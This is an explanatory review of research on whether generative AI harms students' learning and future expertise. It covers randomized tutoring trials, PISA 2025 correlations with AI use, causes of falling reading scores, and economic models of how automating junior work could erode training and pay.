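*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested two chatbots on nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and the students practised it and then all took an exam on it without notes or AI.

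The researchers randomly chose which classes practised with AI. Some had GPT Base, a plain chat window to OpenAI's GPT-4 that answered any question. Others had GPT Tutor, the same model supplied with the correct solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The comparison group had only books and notes. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports the results relative to that group.

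| Chatbot | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The 17% is a relative fall, so if the comparison group averaged 60 out of 100, students who had used GPT Base would average about 50. Bastani and colleagues think these students used the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice.

GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm, but it didn't improve exam results either, even though practice scores more than doubled.

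GPT-4 got about half of the practice problems wrong when it did not have the solutions. Today's models rarely fail at school maths, so the 17% figure may not apply to them. Better explanations could help students learn more, but students have less reason to work anything out when the answers are almost always right.

### What Brazilian students remembered after 45 days

The Turkish exams came straight after practice, so they did not test what students retained. *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports a trial that tested retention with a surprise test after 45 days. In the trial, 120 business undergraduates in Brazil had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT however they liked, while the other half were told to avoid chatbots. The ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of the test questions correctly and the comparison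 group 68.5%, a Cohen's d of 0.68.

The gap is large, but the trial has several weaknesses. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and nobody checked whether the comparison group had avoided AI. The paper is also inconsistent about what students studied, describing the same set of topics for everyone in one passage and a single topic for each student in another. If each student studied only one topic, much of the test covered material that students had met only in classmates' presentations, if at all.

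Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but the trial can't show this because it didn't test what students knew at the start or just after the presentations. For the paper's forgetting curves, Barcaui assumes that both groups knew 100% of the material on day zero. Students who never learned something would get the same score as students who learned and forgot it.

Students with ChatGPT also spent less time on the task, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap shrank from 11 points to 6.5, so shorter study accounts for perhaps 40% of it. The estimate is rough because students reported their own hours and chose how long to study.

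### What students do with the time they save

Unlike the Brazilian students, the American undergraduates in the trial by Contractor and Reyes did better on unaided tests after using ordinary AI tools, even a week later. The 210 students were supervised while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it.

The time limit may explain much of the difference. The American students could not leave early, and those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up. The Brazilian students could stop whenever they had a presentation, and those with ChatGPT stopped much sooner. How students used AI may matter too. In the American trial, the gains lasted among students who used it as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them, although students chose how to use it.

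Homework is more like the Brazilian trial, because nobody makes students keep working once they have an answer. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. The study was not a randomised trial; it used records from ALEKS, an online learning platform. Four of its authors work for the company that owns ALEKS, and the platform competes with chatbots for students' time.

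Fifteen-year-olds in OECD countries reported spending about 1.4 hours a day on homework in 2025, 11% less than in 2022. AI could be one reason, but teachers setting less homework could be another.

### Tutors that make students do the work

In a study of 194 Harvard students published in 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a well-taught physics class in which students worked through problems together. Each student learned one topic with the tutor at home and another in class. The teaching staff prepared worked solutions for the tutor, which took students through them one step at a time. Students typically learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, and in less time. However, the trial covered only two topics, and students took the tests straight after the lessons. Some of the benefit may have come from letting students work at their own pace, which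 a good video or workbook also allows.

The World Bank tested a longer programme in Nigeria in 2024. For six weeks, secondary-school students attended after-school English sessions in which they used Microsoft's Copilot assistant under a teacher's supervision. Martín De Simone and colleagues reported in 2025 that the students' English scores were about 0.23 standard deviations above those of a randomly chosen comparison group. The trial is good evidence that the programme worked, but the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some or all of the gain could have come from the additional hours of English with a teacher rather than from the AI.

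*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) compares human tutors with Google's LearnLM model in British schools. Students who got stuck on a maths website chatted either with a human tutor or with LearnLM, whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. Students helped by LearnLM solved 66% of problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for those helped by a human alone. The researchers want studies lasting several months, with outside exams, before concluding that such gains last.

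In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), Pardos and Bhandari randomly assigned 274 people to practise maths with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the difference between the ChatGPT and tutor groups was not significant. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports a benefit from AI that teachers had adapted to their courses.

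When students use AI on their own, many use it as a shortcut to answers. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a survey of university students in science and technology in which 46% used AI this way and 54% used it to support their own reasoning.

### Why pooled studies report large benefits

A 2025 meta-analysis by Ruiqi Deng and colleagues pooled 69 experiments and found that using ChatGPT raised students' academic performance by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. If that gain were lasting knowledge, the average student with ChatGPT would know more than about three-quarters of those without it.

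But many of the experiments did not measure lasting knowledge. Some graded essays or projects that students had produced with ChatGPT's help, which measures assisted performance. Suppose six of ten studies test students who still have AI and find an effect of 1.0, while the other four test them without it and find an effect of 0.1. If each study counts equally, the average is

(6 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.1) ÷ 10 = 0.64.

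A reader who saw only the 0.64 would take it for a large gain in learning, when students had learned almost nothing extra.

Joshua Weidlich and colleagues criticised Deng's meta-analysis the same year. They argued that many of the studies describe the teaching too vaguely to show what caused the effect. If one class gets ChatGPT, new exercises and instant feedback while the other gets an ordinary lecture, the exercises or the feedback may have caused any difference in results. Novelty can also improve results in short trials, and researchers are more likely to publish a striking benefit than a finding of no effect.

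*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant differences in AI's effects between short and long courses or between types of test. But even in a long course, students can take the final test the day after they last use AI, so this finding doesn't show whether the effects last.

The OECD's own review of the research similarly concluded that chatbots can improve pupils' work without necessarily helping them learn, according to The Star's *AI chatbots can improve student performance* (2026). Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, writes in *PISA 2025* (2026) that the same review found that AI tools designed for education can produce lasting gains, while general-purpose chatbots often do not support deep learning.

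### PISA 2025: students who use AI score lower

PISA is the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The 2025 round covered 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. Students take the test without a chatbot, so it measures what they can do unaided.

The OECD reported in September 2026 that 46% of students in its member countries used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that students who never or almost never used AI to draft writing assignments scored 509 in science, while those who did so every day or almost every day scored 481. This 28-point gap remains after adjusting for socio-economic status, meaning the family's wealth, education and occupations.

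The Star describes the gap as roughly a year and a half of teaching. That follows from the usual rule that 15-year-olds gain about 20 points a year, but the rate varies a lot between countries. Based on estimates in the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, 28 points in science is about one year's progress in Scotland and two years' in the United States. The gap is a little under 0.3 standard deviations, so the two groups' scores overlap heavily.

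Other uses of AI show different patterns. In the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, students who used AI weekly "to help me learn" scored about the same as those who never did, after adjusting for socio-economic status. Those who used it almost every day, or twice a month or less, scored lower. The pattern also varies by country. Schleicher reports that students who regularly used AI to draft text scored 36 points lower in New Zealand but 24 points higher in Thailand.

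Students who used AI to learn at least weekly and whose teachers had asked them to judge the quality of AI answers scored slightly higher than non-users. The difference may be due more to the schools than to the lessons in judging AI answers, which advantaged students were more likely to get. After accounting for the background of students and schools, the OECD found no average link between these lessons and science scores.

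### Are weaker students more likely to use AI?

PISA tested each student once, so it can't show whether the heavy users were already behind before they started using AI. Suppose strong students average 540 points and weaker students 450. If two-thirds of non-users are strong but only one-third of daily users are, the averages are

- non-users: (2 × 540 + 450) ÷ 3 = 510
- daily users: (540 + 2 × 450) ÷ 3 = 480

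The 30-point gap could appear even if AI has changed nobody's score, because students who find writing hard have more reason to ask a chatbot for a draft. Schleicher names this as a possible explanation.

Family background does not explain frequent AI users' lower scores, because these students tend to come from more advantaged families, whose children usually score higher. But the adjustment does not account for earlier grades, reading difficulties or dislike of schoolwork, any of which could lead a student both to use AI and to score badly.

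Students who used AI to summarise texts only once or twice a year scored lower than those who did so between once a month and twice a week, and the same was true of researching new topics. Using a chatbot twice a year can hardly damage anyone's science knowledge, so some other difference between the groups probably explains the rare users' lower scores.

The OECD's public statements have not all been equally careful. *Student school life and beyond* warns that the differences "do not necessarily imply a negative impact of AI use". The summary of the OECD video *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use, reading skills and learning* (2026) says only that higher performers tend to be those who do not use AI. That is true of some uses, but it leaves out the weekly users who did as well as non-users.

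### How much of the decline came before ChatGPT?

Average reading scores in OECD countries fell 28 points between 2015 and 2025, according to the OECD, with 14 of those points lost after the 2022 test. Most students took that test months before ChatGPT launched in late November 2022, so about half of the fall came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it.

The two figures in this calculation have to cover the same countries. The OECD calculates the 14-point fall for 35 of its 38 members, leaving out Costa Rica, Luxembourg and Spain. For its 35-country average, it fits a trend line through the four tests since 2015, which gives a fall of 27 points per decade. Using 27 instead of 28 hardly changes the answer.

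| Subject | 2015–2022 | 2022–2025 | Whole decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −14 | −14 | −28 |
| Mathematics | −13 | −9 | −22 |
| Science | −4 | −3 (not significant) | −7 |

The first column is the difference between the other two. Science scores hardly changed during the years when chatbots spread, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has made students worse at everything.

However, the decline in reading scores sped up after 2022. Schleicher puts the total fall since 2018 at 25 points. Subtracting the 14 points lost from 2022 to 2025 leaves 11 for 2018 to 2022, so the decline went from nearly three points a year to almost five. At the earlier pace, scores would have fallen by about eight points after 2022, six fewer than they did. Those six points are not a reliable estimate of AI's effect. AI could account for more than six if the pandemic worsened the earlier decline and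 then faded, or for less if the pandemic's effects on younger children arrived late.

Tests of younger children support the second possibility. PIRLS, an international reading test, assessed mainly 9- and 10-year-olds in 2016 and 2021. Schleicher reports that most of the later falls in PISA reading scores followed declines in PIRLS. Many of the teenagers who did badly in PISA probably belonged to age groups that already read less well in primary school, before they could have used ChatGPT.

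Comparing countries also gives little support to the idea that AI is the main cause. Schleicher lists nine places with comparable earlier results where more than 40% of students use AI to draft text at least weekly, including Türkiye, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Reading scores rose in five of them between 2022 and 2025, and none of the nine had a drop as large as the OECD average. In Japan and Estonia, where students use AI less for schoolwork, reading scores fell by 13 and 12 points. Several of the nine had low scores and were catching up for other reasons, so the comparison does not show that AI helped.

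Advantaged students use AI more often, and their reading scores fell by 20 points between 2022 and 2025, compared with 4 for disadvantaged students. This result fits the pessimistic view better, and AI could have contributed to the difference. But Schleicher reports that advantaged students also had the largest falls from 2018 to 2025, so the pattern may have begun before 2022.

### The other causes the OECD names

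The OECD's analysis of the reading decline does not list AI among the causes. It describes several smaller changes that may have added up:

- **Attention and effort.** More students rush through a text and answer wrongly, and students report trying less hard on PISA itself. Part of the fall may therefore reflect less effort on the test rather than weaker reading.
- **Disruption.** Teachers in lower secondary schools spent 16% of class time keeping order in 2024, up from 13% in 2018.
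- **Absence.** The share of fourth-grade pupils who missed school at least once every two weeks rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023.
- **Reading habits.** Young people read less for pleasure, and more of them spend over an hour a day on social networks.

The length of school closures during the pandemic does not predict the size of the fall. Sweden had no closures between February and June 2020, and its reading score fell 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica's schools closed for about 20 weeks, and its score did not change significantly. The pandemic may still have done harm in other ways, for example by making absence more normal.

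AI could also contribute to some of these causes. A student who gets summaries from a chatbot may read fewer long texts and lose patience with them. But reading for pleasure was already falling between 2009 and 2018, so AI cannot have started that trend.

### Adult literacy and IQ scores

Surveys of adults are even less informative about AI. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tested literacy in its first round, mostly in 2011–12, and again in 2022–23. Among 27 countries with comparable results, literacy improved only in Finland and Denmark and declined in many others. The second round took place around ChatGPT's launch and in the months after, when few people had used it for long, so AI can explain hardly any of the decline.

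The debate about falling IQ scores also began long before chatbots. Scores rose in many countries for most of the twentieth century, then stalled or fell in some of them. In 2018, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported a decline among Norwegian conscripts born after about 1975. Younger brothers scored lower than older brothers in the same families, which points to a change in the environment rather than in who was having children. In the United States, Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues found that scores fell on several reasoning tests between 2006 and 2018 but rose on a test of mentally rotating shapes. Researchers disagree about whether such results reflect weaker reasoning or changes in schooling, test-taking and the people tested. Both datasets end years before ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show that AI lowered IQ.

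### The Brookings judgement

In January 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*. Mary Burns, Rebecca Winthrop and colleagues concluded that, for now, the risks of generative AI in children's education outweigh the benefits. They based this on a review of more than 400 studies, a panel of experts, and interviews and discussions with over 500 students, parents, teachers and others in 50 countries.

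They called their method a "premortem", in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out what might have caused the failure. This is a sensible way to find dangers early, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Students and teachers can describe what they have noticed, but they can't know how much the same students would have learned without AI. The judgement also covers more than learning, including children's emotional development, their relationships with teachers and their privacy, so someone could agree with it while believing that AI has had little effect on test scores so far.

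The Brookings researchers thought schools and companies could still reduce the risks, and the trials partly support this. In Turkey, the version that gave hints avoided most of the harm caused by the version that gave answers. But even if a school chooses a tutor that gives hints in class, students can still ask an ordinary chatbot for the answer at home.

Schleicher argues that few governments would give millions of children a new vaccine without careful trials, yet schools often adopt technology before anyone has shown that it works. Students with good teachers may lose little by waiting for such trials, but students with no tutor and few teachers could miss out on gains like those in Nigeria.

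## Could lost skills and lost income reinforce each other?

In theory they could. Economists have built models in which AI takes over the work that trains beginners and the country ends up poorer. By late 2026 there was good evidence for the first steps of that argument but very little for the later ones.

The argument is a chain:

1. AI does tasks that firms used to give to beginners.
2. Firms hire fewer beginners.
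3. Fewer people become experts.
4. Workers without expertise depend more on AI.
5. Any other AI user could replace them, so they lose bargaining power and their pay falls.

Lower pay then gives the next generation less reason to learn, and the chain repeats.

The last step is open to question. If experts become scarce while employers still need them, their pay should rise. If AI can replace the experts too, their pay will fall even if they have lost no skill. The chain therefore lowers pay mainly for people who would otherwise have become experts.

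### Why firms train beginners at all

An employer who teaches someone a general skill may lose her to a rival as soon as she is useful. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that firms get round this by having juniors bring in revenue while they learn. A law firm can bill a client $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. That revenue helps pay for her training, but it disappears if AI reviews the contracts.

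Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. They assume that juniors cannot afford to pay for training and cannot credibly promise to pay later. AI then has two opposite effects. It does the simplest work, so a junior has to know more before she is of any use to the firm. But it may also make fully trained people more productive. The outcome depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio:

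ratio = output of a fully trained worker ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Suppose a trained lawyer produces $300 of work an hour and a novice produces $100, a ratio of 3. If AI improves until a novice has to produce $150 to beat it, the ratio drops to 2. The senior lawyer then has less knowledge to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end the career path. But if the same AI raises the trained lawyer's output to $450, the ratio is 3 again.

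Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes several remedies. Trainees could agree to work for lower pay for some years after their training, governments could offer grants or loans, or universities could teach students enough that they are worth more than AI from their first day at work.

Firms may also have their own reasons to keep people learning. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models employers who need skilled staff when AI fails and who compete for workers by offering jobs that build skill. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. In the model, when workers cannot leave, a firm invests most in the least skilled, but when they can, it may invest most in those whose skills are already close to AI's level. Competition for workers could therefore preserve training without helping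 beginners much.

### How losing junior work could make a country poorer

*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) connects lost training to lost income most directly. In its model, people choose between a job that needs no experience and a career in which they must work as juniors before they can do senior work. Machines can do only the junior tasks. When a machine becomes slightly cheaper than a junior, junior pay falls to the machine's cost, and senior pay rises because seniors have more cheap help.

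Suppose people earn $40,000 a year in the first half of this career and $80,000 in the second. With the numbers that Asriyan and his co-authors use for illustration, a machine that costs 10% less than a junior would change these to $36,000 and about $84,300. One year's pay from each half would then total about $120,300, up from $120,000. But people prefer to have money sooner. If they value each later dollar at 80 cents, the two years' pay falls in value from $104,000 to about $103,500.

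Some people therefore choose the job that needs no experience. They would have produced more over a lifetime in the other career, which has to pay more in total to make up for the wait. The economy's total output falls because fewer people enter that career.

In the model, output ends up lower only if the machine is barely worth using, because a much cheaper one raises output by more than the lost experience lowers it. Even then, output rises at first, because the economy still has all the senior workers who trained under the old system, and falls only as they retire. Rising output today is therefore consistent with the model, which makes the model hard to test.

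Asriyan and colleagues tested one of its predictions on US census data from 1970 to 2020. Industries in which robots threatened mainly younger workers' tasks later lost more jobs than industries in which they threatened older workers' tasks. An industry where the threat was one standard deviation more tilted towards younger workers lost about 10% more employment. The results for software were similar. These findings support the idea that automating junior work shrinks an industry, but they don't show that skills or total income fell, and they don't concern generative AI.

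Training can also get worse even if the number of junior jobs doesn't fall. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents a model in which novices pick up unwritten know-how from the expert they work for. If the best experts use machines and take on fewer novices, some novices learn from weaker experts instead, and good practice spreads more slowly. If AI saves the best experts enough supervision time to take on more novices, good practice spreads faster.

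### What if everyone stops learning?

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) is about the knowledge people share rather than careers. A doctor needs general knowledge of how a disease works and specific knowledge of the patient in front of her. She gains both by studying the case. Other doctors benefit from what she learns about the disease, but she gets no reward for that. If AI tells her what she needs to know about the patient, she studies less, and the profession's shared knowledge slowly goes out of date.

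The model assumes that specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. As this shared general knowledge shrinks, people gain less from learning, so they learn even less. If a 1% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by more than 4% (an elasticity above 4), shared knowledge can fall to zero and stay there. If people respond less strongly, AI still reduces shared knowledge, but not to a permanent zero. In both cases, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, while very accurate AI leaves them worse off.

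An elasticity of 4 is very high. Economists usually find that a 1% change in pay changes working hours by less than 1%, although learning may be different. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured this elasticity for learning, and that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. The second objection is serious, because AI systems already help scientists design new proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer it with a version of the model in which AI generates some knowledge, and knowledge then stops falling before it reaches zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that generations in the model don't overlap, so there are no older people to teach the young.

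Some evidence suggests that people are sharing less knowledge publicly. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* reports that public knowledge sharing fell by 25% on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Programmers who ask a chatbot instead may know as much as before, but other people can't read the answers they get.

These models differ on whether better AI would help. In the model by Asriyan and his co-authors, the danger comes from AI that is only slightly better than a junior worker, and more powerful AI removes it. In the model by Acemoglu and his co-authors, the danger grows as AI becomes more accurate. The results differ mainly because Asriyan's machines never do senior work, so experience keeps its value, while Acemoglu's AI provides the knowledge people would otherwise study to gain.

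### A model of the mind, not a measurement

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* has three variables: the ability to reason about new problems, accumulated knowledge, and the capability of machines. It leaves out jobs and pay. Reasoning helps people acquire knowledge, which in turn helps them reason. Without AI, the model settles at about 88 for reasoning and about 105 for knowledge, on a scale like that of an IQ test.

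AI can strengthen or weaken each of these processes, and more capable machines make the change larger. In one set of scenarios, AI wears down reasoning by an amount n but makes reasoning more productive of knowledge by an amount p. Both amounts are fractions of the process's normal strength. With n at 0.5, the model gives these changes in points:

| p | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −5.8 | −4.1 |
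| 0.70 | −2.1 | +3.4 |
| 1.20 | +2.3 | +12.2 |

Both abilities decline when p is less than n and improve when p is more than about 1.9 times n. In other scenarios, AI weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge so much that no stable level remains, and both abilities keep falling.

The researchers chose n and p to see what would follow, so none of these numbers is a finding about people. They know of no record that tracks people's thinking over several years of steady AI use. It was already clear that decline and improvement are both possible, and the model shows that small differences in AI's effects could determine which one happens.

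### When making a skill easier lowers its pay

The opposite view is that AI will let more people do skilled work. Quartz reports that the economist David Autor has argued that "AI used well" could help restore the middle-class jobs that automation and globalisation destroyed. With AI's help, people without elite training could make decisions that only experts make now. The customer-support study fits this view, since beginners gained far more from AI than experienced agents did.

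But a skill that more people have usually earns less. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) explain that automation can raise or lower an occupation's pay, depending on whether it takes over the simpler tasks or the expert ones. When machines take over the simpler tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. Pay falls when machines take over the expert tasks, because more people can then do the job. Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018.

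| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that computers took over | Mostly the simpler ones | Mostly the expert ones |
| US workers | 1.62 million → 1.11 million | 0.54 million → 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay, adjusted for prices | $13.07 → $18.17 | $14.30 → $12.43 |

The same pattern held across 303 occupations. A measure of exposure alone would have missed it, because both kinds of clerk were highly exposed.

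Lower pay in an occupation doesn't mean everyone in it is worse off. Suppose translators earn $40 an hour and warehouse workers earn $18. If AI lets warehouse workers translate well enough and the rate drops to $25, the translators lose 38% and the warehouse workers who switch gain 39%. The gap has narrowed, partly because translators earn less. If AI can later translate without human help, both groups lose the work.

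When automation raises pay by removing a job's simple tasks, it can also make training harder. The simple tasks that computers took from accounting clerks are the kind that beginners do first. Issues in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox* agrees with Autor that high-level judgement will stay valuable, but raises a concern about how people will acquire it. They do so by struggling with difficult work early in their careers, so losing that work could eventually reduce the supply of experts.

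### Which steps have data

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI does beginners' tasks | Direct: about three-quarters of new code at Google in 2026, for example |
| Firms hire fewer beginners | Good data on the decline, but AI's share of the blame is uncertain |
| Fewer people become experts | Short trials in which people learn less with AI; otherwise models |
| Workers depend more on AI | Experiments on overreliance, but little on whether lost skill causes it |
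| Bargaining power and pay fall | Conflicting pay data, none of which isolates lost skill as the cause |

The Google figure comes from Singh and colleagues, who note that engineers still approve the code. The third step matters most, and it is too early to observe. Someone who failed to get a first job in 2023 would not have been a senior engineer or a law partner by 2026 even if hired. Researchers could learn something sooner by tracking where these people went. Ide notes that the hiring studies don't yet do this, though there are anecdotes of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. If those firms train them well, the chain breaks at this step.

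Testing the whole chain would require measuring the same people's skills and earnings over several years. The Danish study tracks each worker's monthly earnings but doesn't test what they can do without AI. The colonoscopy studies measured doctors' unaided performance but not their pay. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compares several years of practice records from people who had access to AI with their later results in tests that banned it. This is closer to the evidence needed for the third step, but it covers skill rather than income. Adding a short unaided test every year or two to a survey like the Danish one would show whether workers who lose skill also fall behind in pay.
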